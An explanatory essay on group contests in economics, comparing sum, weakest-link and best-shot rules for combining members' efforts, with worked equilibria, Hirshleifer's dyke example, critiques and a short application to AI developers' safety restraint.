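# Weakest-link, best-shot and additive group effort in contests, and which rule fits defence against advanced AI

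## How a group's effort can be a sum, a minimum or a maximum

In a group contest, teams spend effort to win something that only one team can have. Examples include consortia racing for a patent and towns lobbying a county for its road budget. Economists study these contests with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Who works, who idles and which group wins all depend heavily on how the efforts of a group's members combine. This also matters for defence against dangerous AI systems, because many companies and governments are each responsible for part of that defence, and one careless member might undo the work of the rest.

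An aggregation rule is the function that turns members' efforts into the group's effort. Suppose a group's three members make efforts of 10, 4 and 1. Under the sum rule, the group's effort is the total, 15. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest effort, 1, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest, 10. If the third member adds one unit, the sum rises to 16, the minimum doubles to 2, and the maximum stays at 10. If the first member adds the unit instead, the sum and the maximum rise but the minimum doesn't change.

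Each rule has everyday examples, some of which appear in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011). When townspeople lobby, their efforts add up. When every member of a design team submits a design and the judges look only for the best one, the rule is best-shot. When each member has a separate task and the team loses if any task fails, the rule is weakest-link.

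### The island and its dykes

Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link and best-shot rules to economics in 1983, when he compared them with the ordinary sum. He was studying voluntary contributions to public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys whether or not they helped to pay. His best-known example is Anarchia, a low-lying island with no government, where each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore to whatever height he likes. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so the whole island is only as protected as its lowest dyke allows.

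Asteroid defence is the opposite case, because one successful interception protects the whole planet and a second adds nothing. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains this in a short account of Hirshleifer's categories. A research breakthrough that everyone can use works the same way.

Hirshleifer concluded that people should free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, with the sum rule in between. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) restated this ordering before testing it. Under the sum rule, my neighbour's contribution can stand in for mine, so I am tempted to let him make it. Under the weakest-link rule it can't, and an islander on Anarchia who builds a low dyke and relies on his neighbours' floods himself along with them. Under the best-shot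 rule, one contributor is enough and everyone else's effort is wasted, so all but one have reason to stop. That one contributor may still provide the good. Econ Focus points out, for example, that a rich country with a great deal to lose might pay for asteroid defence by itself.

Little free-riding is not the same as a high dyke, however. To see why, it helps to have the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single player gains by changing only his own. Suppose two people each decide whether to contribute to a weakest-link good. Contributing costs 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. If both contribute, each ends up with 1, and neither wants to withdraw. If neither contributes, each ends up with 0, and neither wants to start alone, because a lone contributor pays 1 and gets nothing back. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. (There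 is a third, in which each contributes with probability one half.)

If dykes can be any height, there are more equilibria, and *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) works out the whole set. Each member has a preferred height, which he would choose if his own dyke alone set the level of protection. He wants to match the lowest of the other dykes, but he will not build above his preferred height. So any common height from zero up to the lowest preferred height is an equilibrium, and everyone is better off at a higher one. Hirshleifer took the highest as the natural outcome. Cornes and Hartley reply that experiments have not supported the assumption that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

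Some theorists deal with this by requiring more than a Nash equilibrium. As adapted to group contests, a coalition-proof equilibrium is one in which no set of members of the same group would gain by changing their efforts together. In the two-person game, this rules out the equilibrium in which neither person contributes, because the pair would gain by starting to contribute together. The equilibrium in which both contribute remains, and this is Hirshleifer's favoured outcome. But the stricter concept assumes that members can coordinate on a change that benefits them all, which is often in doubt.

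Even the best equilibrium can be too low when members want different things. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a three-page note correcting a diagram in the original article, shows this most clearly. The diagram's indifference curves, which join the combinations that a contributor likes equally well, bent where they should have been straight. When A's dyke is the lower one, extra height on B's dyke is worth nothing to A, so A's preferences depend only on his own dyke. The correction did not change the article's argument. If A would build no higher than 3 metres and B no higher than 5, the best equilibrium is 3 metres. Between 3 and 5, one owner can gain only at the other's expense, but the best height for the two together lies in that range, provided that each extra metre costs more than the last. To reach it, B would have to pay A to build higher or force him to.

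### Can an islander wall himself in?

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a University of Tasmania working paper from 2000, Brooks argues that the imaginary island cannot support the theory that has relied heavily on it. An islander who wants more protection could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland boundary.

Brooks illustrates this with a square island split equally between two owners. Each owner's coast is two sides of the square long, and the boundary between them is one side long. If A distrusts B's dyke, he can enclose his own half with three sides of dyke instead of two. He is then safe whatever B does, and the two can have different levels of protection. B can use A's inner wall and build only along his own coast. Separate defence takes five sides of dyke in total, compared with four for a common dyke around the shore. On this account,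 much of the islanders' gain from cooperating is the saving on the middle wall. Brooks shows that if B cares very little about floods, the two may do better in total with A walled in and B unprotected than with a common dyke. If B cares more, a common dyke with the right division of costs can leave both better off.

He also attacks the other stock examples. A wartime convoy is supposed to move at the speed of its slowest ship, but convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic alone. In the First World War an army could lose a section of its front without the whole front collapsing. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, but he says bridges were never built from chain. He is wrong about that, because the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars and fell in 1967 when one bar broke.

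Nobody seems to have published an answer to Brooks, and economists went on telling the story. His objection is good but narrower than he makes it sound. He accepts that once the islanders rely on a single dyke round the shore, the lowest point sets everyone's protection, and an owner who raises only his own stretch wastes his money. He shows that the weakest-link rule holds only if members have no affordable way of protecting themselves separately, a condition missing from the story. Some systems plainly meet this condition. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, a paper on contests over infrastructure, applies Hirshleifer's term to power grids and oil pipelines, where the failure of one component may disable the whole system, and a stretch of pipeline gains nothing from a wall round itself. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, raise a milder doubt. They note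 that on an uneven island a higher dyke may do its owner some good even when his neighbour's is low, which puts the case somewhere between the weakest-link rule and the sum.

Real dyke-builders faced both problems. *Wresting Land from the Sea* (Bagus, 2006) reports that villages on the German North Sea coast began about a thousand years ago by building ring dykes round their own houses and fields, much as Brooks would expect. As the villages grew, the rings joined up, and by 1300 they formed a continuous defence. The law that developed with them required each landowner to maintain his own section and help others in an emergency. An owner who refused lost his land, and one who wanted to be rid of the duty stuck a shovel in the dyke and gave up his property. In Steding, near Bremen, the law prescribed that a man whose neglect caused a breach be buried alive in the dyke.

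Bagus, writing in a libertarian journal, tells this history to show that dykes do not need a state, but it is at least as relevant to the weakest-link rule. These communities treated one man's bad section as a danger to everybody, and they did not rely on his own interest in staying dry to make him repair it. The rule that whoever will not dyke must leave also removes an owner who would stop at 3 metres when his neighbours want 5.

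### When the most reckless member decides

People often describe a shared danger the other way round, by its worst source, and say that the most reckless laboratory or state determines how much risk everyone runs. This is a weakest-link claim, though it can look like a best-shot claim because "most" is a maximum.

Suppose three AI developers each choose how tightly to limit their own systems for safety, and their levels of restraint are 10, 4 and 1. If the danger from each developer is 10 minus its restraint, the dangers are 0, 6 and 9. The greatest danger comes from the developer with the least restraint. In symbols, max(10 − rᵢ) = 10 − min(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the restraint of developer i. The least restrained developer is also the most dangerous under any other formula in which more restraint means less danger.

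The translation matters because the results about free-riding concern whatever each party would rather leave others to supply, which here is restraint. When the most reckless developer decides the outcome, one careful developer is no help if another is careless. Someone who mistook this for a best-shot situation would expect one careful developer to be enough and the others to relax their own care. Whether the danger from AI really depends on the single worst developer is a separate question, as is whether a country could wall itself in like Brooks's islander.

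### A prize and a rival

The height of the sea does not depend on what the islanders build, but a rival group responds to what its opponent does, so economists model the rivalry as a contest. Each contestant puts in effort that it cannot get back, and its chance of winning rises with its effort relative to the other side's.

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into their chances of winning. The most common family of these formulas goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980. Its simplest member is the lottery contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If one side makes an effort of 10 and the other 5, the first wins two times in three. In an all-pay auction, the side with the higher effort always wins, so 10 is certain to beat 9.9 as well as 5. Neither side gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses.

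The lottery contest between two single players has a neat solution. Let player 1 value winning at v₁ and make effort x₁, and let v₂ and x₂ be the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is the chance of winning times the valuation, less the effort:

v₁ · x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

A little more effort costs player 1 exactly that much and raises the expected winnings at a rate of v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². It pays to go on until this rate falls to 1, that is, until v₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)². For player 2 the condition is v₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)². The right-hand sides are the same, so v₁x₂ = v₂x₁, and the players' efforts stand in the same proportion as their valuations. Substituting x₂ = x₁v₂/v₁ into the first condition gives

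x₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)²

and, by the same steps, x₂ = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)².

When both players value the prize at 60, each player's effort is 60² × 60/120² = 15. Each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 30 − 15 = 15. If one player stayed at 15, the other's expected payoff would fall to about 14.3 by raising effort to 20 and to 14 by lowering it to 10, so neither wants to change. With valuations of 90 and 60, the efforts are 21.6 and 14.4, and the player with the higher valuation wins 60% of the time.

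The all-pay auction has no equilibrium in which each player chooses a fixed effort. If both chose 15, either could win for certain by choosing slightly more. With valuations of 60 each, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with every effort between 0 and 60 equally likely. An effort of x then wins with probability x/60, so its expected payoff is 60 · x/60 − x = 0. This is the same for every x, so neither player can do better by favouring one effort over another. Each player's average effort is 30, twice that in the lottery contest.

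Extending a contest from single players to groups requires an aggregation rule and a group public-good prize, which every member of the winning group enjoys whether or not they contributed. Suppose the group whose members make efforts of 10, 4 and 1 faces a rival group whose three members make efforts of 5 each. Each group's total effort is 15.

| Rule | Effort of the 10, 4, 1 group | Effort of the 5, 5, 5 group | Chance of the 10, 4, 1 group in a lottery contest | Winner of an all-pay auction |
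|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 | 50% | Tie |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 5 | 17% | 5, 5, 5 group |
| Best-shot | 10 | 5 | 67% | 10, 4, 1 group |

Members of one group may also value the prize differently. In Sheremeta's main example, one member of a three-person group values winning at 60 and the other two value it at 30 each, and the rival group has the same make-up. He notes that the numbers can equally stand for differences in ability or in the cost of effort.

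Suppose the members of such a group make efforts of 10, 4 and 1, the member who makes the effort of 10 values winning at 60, and each member of the rival group makes an effort of 5. In a lottery contest under the weakest-link rule, the member who makes an effort of 1 can raise the group's chance of winning from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7 by adding one unit. He values winning at 30, so that unit is worth about 3.6 to him and costs him 1. The same unit would be worth about 0.5 to him under the sum rule and nothing under the best-shot rule. The member who values winning at 60 could drop nine of his ten units under the weakest-link rule without changing the group's chance. Under the best-shot rule, cutting his effort from 10 to 9 would save him 1 but reduce his expected winnings by about 1.4.

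## Contests decided by total effort or by the best member

Under the sum rule, a contest between two groups can reduce to a contest between two people. Most research on group contests goes back to *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990), which studies groups of different sizes competing for a prize that everyone in the winning group would enjoy. One of its examples is a pollution clean-up that two localities both want. In its basic model, everyone has the same wealth and is risk-neutral, caring only about their average payoff.

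In a lottery contest between groups, a member weighs extra effort as a single player would, but with the groups' total efforts in place of individual efforts. If he values winning at v, his group's total is X and the rival group's is Y, extra effort costs him 1 per unit and raises his expected winnings at the rate v · Y/(X + Y)². This rate depends on his own effort only through the total X, so members with the same valuation all want to stop at the same total, whoever supplies it.

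Suppose each group has three members who all value winning at 60. The rate at which effort raises a member's expected winnings equals 1 when both groups' totals are 15, because 60 × 15/30² = 1. Efforts of 5, 5 and 5 are an equilibrium, as are 10, 4 and 1, or 15, 0 and 0. A single player who valued winning at 60 would also choose 15, so the two extra members add nothing to the group's total effort. Katz and his colleagues found, in Sheremeta's summary, that a group's effort depends on how much its members value the prize and not on how many there are.

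### The member with most to gain

When members value the prize differently, the division of the work is no longer open. In *Effort Levels in Contests*, a 1993 article that Springer reprinted in 2001, Baik found that only the member with the highest valuation contributes.

The group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30, facing an identical group, shows why. The fraction Y/(X + Y)² is the same for everyone in a group, so extra effort is always worth twice as much to the strong member, whose valuation is 60, as to either weak member. Each unit of effort costs the member who contributes it 1. If a weak member is contributing and has no wish to change, extra effort must be worth exactly 1 per unit to him. It is then worth 2 to the strong member, who will contribute more. The strong member stops only when extra effort is worth 1 per unit to him, and by then it is worth a half to the weak members, who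 do best to contribute nothing.

That leaves two strong members facing each other as single players would, so the efforts in each group are 15, 0 and 0, and each strong member has an expected payoff of 15. Each weak member makes no effort and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 30 to him, so his expected payoff is also 15, even though the strong member values the prize twice as much.

Baik (2023), in *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, proves this result for a much wider class of contests than the lottery. The proof assumes that the chance of winning depends on the groups' totals and rises smoothly, at a falling rate, with a group's own total, and that every member faces the same constant cost per unit of effort. All-pay auctions don't meet the smoothness condition, but Baik, Kim and Na (2001), in *Bidding for a group-specific public-good prize*,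 found the same division of labour there. If the example were an all-pay auction, each strong member would have an expected payoff of zero, like a single player in such an auction, while his idle teammates would still get 15 each.

A group therefore gains when its interest in the prize is concentrated in one member. Sheremeta compares a group whose members value the prize at 90, 15 and 15 with one whose members value it at 60, 30 and 30. Both groups' valuations add up to 120, but the contest is between the members with valuations of 90 and 60, and the first group wins 60% of the time.

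The strong member exerts less effort than would be best for his group, because he ignores what winning is worth to his teammates. Against a rival effort of 15, the combined payoff of the 60, 30 and 30 group would be highest at an effort of about 27. But if both groups acted in their members' joint interest, each would exert an effort of 30 and still win only half the time. Each group's combined payoff would fall from 45 to 30, so free-riding within the groups leaves both better off.

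Free-riding hurts a group whose rival has no free-riders. Suppose the group whose members value winning at 60, 30 and 30 faces a single opponent who values it at 120, as much as the three members combined. The strong member makes an effort of 13.3 and the opponent 26.7, so the group wins one time in three. If its members could act as one, they would win half the time.

A strong member may also have too small a budget for the effort he would like to make. Baik also found that, when budgets are limited, weak members still free-ride on strong ones, but less. If each strong member in the example can spend only 5, the weak members in each group add 2.5 between them, bringing the group's total to 7.5. At that total, extra effort is worth exactly 1 per unit to a member with a valuation of 30. If each strong member can spend 10, the weak members add nothing.

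### When each unit costs more than the last

So far each unit of effort has cost the same. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, argue that this is often unrealistic. A person spending his own money on a campaign gives up more important things as he spends more. Each extra dollar would cost him the same if he could borrow as much as he liked at a fixed interest rate, but lenders rarely allow that. Each extra hour also costs more than the last, because a day has only 24 hours. Esteban and Ray expect costs to rise most steeply for poorer people, who find it harder to borrow and more often contribute time instead of money.

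Economists call such costs convex. In Esteban and Ray's model, the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing, so it is worth making for anyone who values the prize at all. The members of each group in that model are alike, but the same reasoning applies to the strong and weak members of the earlier example. Let an effort of x cost x²/15, so that extra effort costs 2x/15 per unit. In equilibrium, the strong member of each group makes an effort of 7.5 and the two weak members make 3.75 each, so the total is again 15. At these efforts, an extra unit is worth 1 to the strong member and costs 2 × 7.5/15 = 1, while for each weak member it is worth 0.5 and costs 2 × 3.75/15 = 0.5, so nobody wants to change.

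The weak members now supply half the group's effort instead of none. They still free-ride somewhat, since each would do more if he took his teammates' interests into account. Epstein and Mealem (2009), in *Group specific public goods, orchestration of interest groups with free riding*, also combine unequal valuations with non-linear costs, and conclude that the amount of free-riding depends on the returns to effort.

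Sheremeta remarks that weak members no longer stay idle in equilibrium when costs are convex. That is true under Esteban and Ray's assumption about the first bit of effort, but not for every convex cost. If an effort of x costs x + x²/30, even the first bit costs 1 per unit. The strong member then makes an effort of about 9.3. Extra effort is then worth about 0.8 per unit to a weak member, which is less than it would cost him, so he stays idle. How much of the work falls on one person therefore depends on the cost of the others' first bit of effort, as well as on how fast the cost rises afterwards.

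### Members who want their own group to lose

When towns compete to host a new airport or housing development, some of their residents would hate to have it. Baik gives these residents negative valuations and lets them help the rival town's bid. A supporter of town A's bid and an opponent of town B's are effectively on the same side, since both want A to win. On each side, only the person with the most at stake contributes, after an adjustment for how effective it is to help the other town. Exactly two people are therefore active, and they may live in the same town. Both live in A, and nobody in B contributes, when A's keenest supporter cares more than B's fiercest opponent and A's fiercest opponent cares more than B's keenest supporter.

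*Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) instead lets a hostile member subtract from his own group's effort. Suppose each group has a strong member who values winning at 60 and a hostile member who would be harmed if the group won, and that a unit of sabotage cancels a unit of effort. If nobody sabotages, each strong member makes an effort of 15, and each hostile member can expect to suffer half the harm. A hostile member could remove this danger by spending 15 to cancel his group's whole effort, which is worth doing if the harm is more than 30.

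Partial sabotage is never the hostile member's best choice, because each additional unit of sabotage damages his group's chances more than the one before. If the harm is below 30, he does nothing and the others compete as if he weren't there. If the harm is above 120 in both groups, the strong members give up, and the two hostile members compete to make their own groups lose. Between 30 and 120, there is no equilibrium in which everyone chooses a fixed effort.

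Under the sum rule, an idle member doesn't reduce the group's total effort, which is the rule's main attraction for a group that can't rely on everybody. In Baik and Lee's model, this advantage holds only if the worst a member can do is nothing. A hostile member who cares enough can bring the total to zero on his own by spending as much effort as he cancels.

### Why the strongest member may stay idle

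Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, worked out the equilibria of lottery contests under the best-shot rule for any number of groups of any size. Their examples include fourball golf, in which the better score of two partners counts, and joint research ventures in which one partner's high-quality innovation makes the others' obsolete.

At most one member of each group makes any effort. If two members did, the one making less could save his effort without affecting his group's chance of winning. In a tie, either could do so. At least two groups must be active, because a group with no active opponent would win with any effort at all, so its active member would keep reducing his effort. The contest is therefore between single players, each representing a group.

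With more than two groups, some may stay out. If one member competes for each of two groups, with valuations v₁ and v₂, their efforts add up to v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). A third group joins only if one of its members has a valuation higher than this total, which is 30 when v₁ and v₂ are both 60.

One equilibrium is the same as under the sum rule. When the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30 faces an identical group, the strongest member of each makes an effort of 15 and the others make none. An equilibrium in which the highest-valuation members do the work always exists. But Chowdhury and colleagues found that there can also be "perverse" equilibria, in which a member with a lower valuation works and the strongest member, the "top gun" of the paper's title, does nothing.

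Suppose one weak member in each group makes an effort of 7.5. Each is doing the best he can against the other, because 30 × 7.5/15² = 1. The strong member makes no effort and has an even chance of winning a prize worth 60 to him, so his expected payoff is 30. If he did make an effort, his best choice would be about 13.7, which would raise his group's chance of winning to about 65%. His expected winnings would rise to 38.8, but subtracting his effort leaves about 25, which is less than the 30 he expects if he makes none.

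This could not happen under the sum rule, because the strong member could add to his teammate's 7.5 and each extra unit of effort would be worth 2 to him. Under the best-shot rule, his first 7.5 units would only replace effort that the group already has.

The temptation to stay out has a limit, and the algebra for it is short. Let V be the strong member's valuation, v the active teammate's, Y the rival group's effort and p the chance of winning while the teammate does the work. Staying out is worth pV to the strong member. If he steps in, his best effort is √(VY) − Y, which leaves him with a payoff of (√V − √Y)². The teammate has chosen his own effort optimally, and this implies that Y = v(1 − p)². The strong member therefore stays out if

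pV ≥ (√V − (1 − p)√v)²

Let r be the ratio of the valuations, V/v. Dividing by v, expanding the square and cancelling a factor of 1 − p gives

(√r − 1)² ≤ p, or r ≤ (1 + √p)²

In the example p is one half, so the limit is (1 + √½)², or about 2.9. The strong member values winning only twice as much as the weak member does, which is well below the limit. He would have to value it at more than about 87 before he took over from a teammate who values it at 30.

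Since p is always less than 1, the limit is below 4, so a member who values the prize four times as much as a teammate will never leave the work to him. The limit is lower in a group that is likely to lose, where the strong member has less to gain by relying on his teammate.

The example has nine equilibria, because any of the three members of one group can face any of the three members of the other. If a strong member faces a weak one, their efforts are 13.3 and 6.7. The strong member of the weak one's group stays idle because he expects a payoff of 20 from doing so and would expect about 17 from taking over. Total effort is highest, at 30, when both strong members work, and lowest, at 15, when two weak members do.

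Strong members can gain from the perverse outcome. When weak members do the work in both groups, each group still wins half the time and saves 7.5 in effort. The strong member's payoff rises from 15 to 30, the idle weak member's stays at 15, and the active weak member's falls from 15 to 7.5. The waste of talent matters more to an outsider who wants high effort, such as the sponsor of a research competition. It also matters to a group whose rival sends its strongest member.

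Chowdhury and colleagues use these results to explain why strong countries or firms join alliances. If the strongest member always does the work, his payoff is 15 in the example, the same as if he fought the same opponent alone. This is an instance of what the economist Mancur Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. In a perverse equilibrium, the strongest member gets 30 by belonging to a group. He therefore has a reason to join if he expects that equilibrium, but the model gives no grounds for expecting it. Chowdhury and colleagues also mention that he might join because potential teammates left outside could become opponents.

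Sheremeta treats the equilibrium in which the strong members work as the best one for the group, and points out that the other equilibria give members very unequal payoffs. When the strong members work, every member gets 15, which may well appeal to people who care about fairness. But by the usual test, an outcome is better for a group only if no member loses by it, and each strong member loses 15 when the strong members take over the work in both groups. Members who consider only their own payoffs therefore don't agree on which equilibrium is best.

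### Several members trying at once

The rule that at most one member works applies to equilibria in which everyone chooses a definite effort. In a best-shot all-pay auction, players choose their effort at random, so a member can't know in advance whether his will count. *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information* (Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan, 2013) shows that several members of a group may then be active at once.

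The motivating example is the American practice of letting outsiders file court briefs in support of one side. The best-shot rule seems to fit this better than the additive rule, because a brief that repeats another's arguments adds very little. But a model with only one active member on each side can't explain why outsiders filed more than 150 briefs in the 2012 Supreme Court case on the Affordable Care Act.

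Take two groups whose members all value winning at 60, and suppose two members of each are active. In the equilibrium, each of the four chooses an effort between 0 and 40, and the chance that a given player's effort is below x is the cube root of x/40. The chance that all three of the others are below x is then x/40. A player who makes an effort of x therefore wins with his own effort with probability x/40. Otherwise somebody else has the highest effort, and one time in three that person is his teammate. His expected payoff is

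60 · [x/40 + (1 − x/40)/3] − x = 20

This doesn't depend on x, so he is willing to choose it at random. The chance that a teammate will win the prize for him is worth 20 even if he makes no effort. A single player in an all-pay auction has no teammates, and his expected payoff is zero.

With three members in each group, there are also equilibria with one or three of them active:

| Active members in each group | Highest effort anyone makes | Average effort of an active member | Average total for the group | Average best effort in the group | Payoff of an active member | Payoff of an idle member |
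|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 6 | 18 | 13.5 | 24 | none idle |

More active members mean a weaker group effort, because each can hope that another will do the job and each holds back in case his own effort is wasted. With three active members, a quarter of the members' combined effort is wasted on average. The members are still better off in total, because the rival group also holds back and each group still wins half the time. Barbieri and colleagues conclude that free-riding can benefit the players by weakening competition between the groups, much as it does under the sum rule. Someone who needed one very good effort would prefer the equilibrium with a single active member.

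These models assume that everyone knows everyone else's valuation. In *Private-information group contests*, Barbieri and Malueg (2016) assume instead that each member knows only his own. They study a symmetric equilibrium, in which all members use the same rule to choose their effort based on their valuation. Adding groups may raise or lower each group's performance, but it always raises the expected best effort across the whole contest.

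An example shows what private valuations do to free-riding. Suppose two groups of three compete, and each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. A member with a valuation of v gains from a little more effort only if two things are true. Both teammates must have lower valuations, or his effort would not be the group's best, and the probability of this is (v/60)². The extra effort must also carry him past the best of the three rivals. Their highest valuation falls close to v with a probability density of 3(v/60)²/60. Multiplying these together and by v, and adding up the gains from zero to his valuation, gives an equilibrium effort of

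30 · (v/60)⁶

Everyone with a positive valuation now makes some effort, but most make very little. A member with a valuation of 30 makes an effort of about 0.5, compared with 7.5 if he were competing alone against a single rival. At a valuation of 45 the effort is 5.3, and at 60 it is 30. A member holds back because a teammate may want the prize more, and he makes a serious effort only when that is unlikely. The perverse outcome disappears, since the best effort always comes from the member with the highest valuation. But the other members' efforts are wasted. On average, a group's efforts total 12.9, and its best effort is 10.

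Telling members their teammates' valuations can reduce this hesitation. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, study a similar contest in which people first decide whether to take part. They compare keeping all valuations private with telling participants their teammates' valuations but not their rivals'. This disclosure always raises the sum of the groups' best efforts. That sum is even greater than the total effort of all participants under full privacy, including wasted effort.

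In the example with two groups of three, suppose everyone takes part and each member learns his teammates' valuations. If the member with the highest valuation then acts for the group, his effort averages 19.3, almost twice the previous average best effort of 10. In contests between single players, however, there is no free-riding to reduce, and revealing valuations always lowers expected total effort. In group contests where members also learn their rivals' valuations, total effort may rise or fall.

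Disclosure within a group helps only if the members settle on the one with the highest valuation to do the work. The perverse equilibria that Chowdhury and colleagues describe occur even when everyone knows all the valuations, so knowing who should act doesn't guarantee that this member will.

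## Contests decided by the weakest member

In team-pursuit speed skating, a team's time is the time of its last skater. A fast skater gains nothing by finishing well ahead of his teammates, and he can't skate for them. *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes* (Lee, 2012) analyses contests between groups like this, where each group's chance of winning depends on the smallest effort by any of its members.

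Because effort above the group's lowest achieves nothing, everyone in a group makes the same effort in equilibrium, and nobody free-rides.

Each member will match his teammates' effort only up to the level he would choose if he could set the group's effort alone. In a lottery contest, that level is √(vY) − Y for a member with valuation v facing a rival effort of Y, as under the best-shot rule. It corresponds to an islander's preferred height for his dyke. The level rises with v, so the member with the lowest valuation stops first, and no member will exert more effort than he does.

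The ceiling on each member's effort is 7.5 when the group with valuations of 60, 30 and 30 faces an identical group. Each weak member prefers an effort of √(30 × 7.5) − 7.5 = 7.5 when the rival group's effort is 7.5. The strong member would prefer 13.7 but also makes 7.5, because any extra effort would be wasted.

Any lower common effort is also an equilibrium. If all six people make an effort of 3, nobody can raise his group's effort alone. Nobody wants to cut his own effort either, because the last unit is worth 30 × 3/6² = 2.5 even to a weak member and costs him 1. The two groups can also make different efforts, such as 5 each in one and 7 each in the other, but nobody makes more than 7.5 in any equilibrium.

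Only one of these equilibria is coalition-proof. If everyone exerts an effort of 3, the members of one group would all gain by raising their effort to 6.5 together. The rival group would then have reason to raise its own effort, and at least one group would want to change its effort until both reach 7.5. Lee proves that there is always exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium.

Under the sum rule, only the strong member made any effort, and everyone's expected payoff was 15. Under the weakest-link rule, every member contributes 7.5, so the strong member's expected payoff rises to 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 and each weak member's falls to 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. The weakest-link rule also puts a group at a disadvantage if its interest is concentrated in one member. A group with valuations of 90, 15 and 15 beats one with 60, 30 and 30 in 60% of contests under the sum rule, but in only a third under the weakest-link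 rule, because the odds then depend on each group's lowest valuation, 15 against 30.

### Caring too little and expecting too little

A weakest-link group can do badly because one member cares too little. Suppose one of the weak members values winning at 10 instead of 30. At best, his group then makes an effort of 1.9 against the rival's 5.6 and wins one time in four. His teammates would both like to do more, but reassuring him that they will doesn't help, because he already believes them and doesn't want to do more himself.

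A group can also do badly because its members expect too little of each other. Suppose their valuations are 60, 30 and 30, each makes an effort of 3, and each member of the rival group makes an effort of 5. The group wins 37.5% of the time. If all its members raised their effort to 7.2, it would win 59% of the time and every one of them would be better off. No member gains by raising their effort alone, but a promise to raise it together would be enough if they all believed it.

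The two groups look alike from outside, since everyone in both makes the same small effort. They differ in what members would do if they were sure the others would match them. Subsidizing the reluctant member raises the ceiling on the group's effort but doesn't make anyone expect the group to reach it, and a promise can't take the group above that ceiling.

Low expectations can leave members of both groups better off. If everyone makes an effort of 3 instead of 7.5, each group still wins half the time and every member makes 4.5 less effort. A group gains by coordinating on higher effort if its rival doesn't do the same. Hirshleifer's island had no rival, so raising the common dyke, up to the lowest height any islander preferred, was better for everyone.

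### When the higher effort always wins

Single players in an all-pay auction can't settle on fixed efforts, but groups can under the weakest-link rule, because no member can outbid the rival group alone. Suppose everyone in the two groups with valuations of 60, 30 and 30 makes an effort of 10, and the groups tie. A member who raises his effort leaves his group's effort at 10. If he lowers it, his group loses, so he does best to make no effort and get nothing. If everyone stays at 10, even a member with a valuation of 30 expects half of 30 minus his effort, or 15 − 10 = 5.

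Chowdhury, Lee and Topolyan (2015), in *The Max-Min Group Contest*, found that any common effort can be an equilibrium if it is no more than half the lowest valuation in either group, which is 15 here. With more groups, the limit is the lowest valuation in any group divided by the number of groups.

These equilibria depend on teammates being unable to act together. If the members of one group agreed to raise their effort from 10 to 10.1, they would be certain to win, and a weak member's payoff would rise from 5 to 19.9. A small joint increase would also benefit a group at every other common effort, so none of these equilibria is coalition-proof. In *Correlated play in weakest-link and best-shot group contests*, Barbieri and Topolyan (2024) study teammates who can coordinate through a shared random signal, which lets a group vary its effort unpredictably while keeping its members' efforts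 matched.

In other equilibria of the weakest-link auction, members choose their efforts at random and independently. Smaller groups then have an advantage, because each member has fewer teammates who might waste his effort by doing nothing. Suppose a group of two faces a group of three and everyone values winning at 60. In one equilibrium that Chowdhury and colleagues describe, both members of the pair always make some effort, up to 13.3, but each member of the larger group makes no effort a third of the time. All three are active together only 30% of the time, and the pair wins 88% of the contests.

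### Not knowing how much a teammate cares

Small groups also have an advantage when people know only their own costs. In *Group contests with private information and the “Weakest Link”*, Barbieri, Kovenock and colleagues (2019) found that members of the smaller group bid more aggressively if the groups are otherwise alike. If the groups also differ in other ways, there is no general rule.

The model by Barbieri and colleagues has many equilibria. At one extreme, people with different costs all choose different efforts, and at the other, everyone chooses the same effort regardless of cost. They found that closer coordination of this kind among teammates may not raise welfare.

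The earlier all-pay example of two groups of three, with private valuations between 0 and 60 instead of private costs, shows how much effort goes to waste. Take the equilibrium in which people with higher valuations make higher efforts, and let t be a member's valuation divided by 60. Extra effort helps him only if both teammates have higher valuations than his, which has probability (1 − t)², since otherwise one of them is holding the group back. It must also carry his group past the weakest member of the rival group. Working through the gains as in the best-shot case gives an effort of

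6 · [1 − (1 − t)⁵(1 + 5t)]

Under the weakest-link rule, a member with a valuation of 30 makes an effort of 5.3 and one with a valuation of 60 makes an effort of 6. Under the best-shot rule, the same two people would make efforts of 0.5 and 30. Moderately interested members work much harder under the weakest-link rule because the group depends on them, while the most interested members hold back because a teammate will probably do less. Total group effort averages 12.9 under both rules, but the group's best effort averages 10 in the best-shot contest, while its weakest effort averages only 2.5 in the weakest-link contest.

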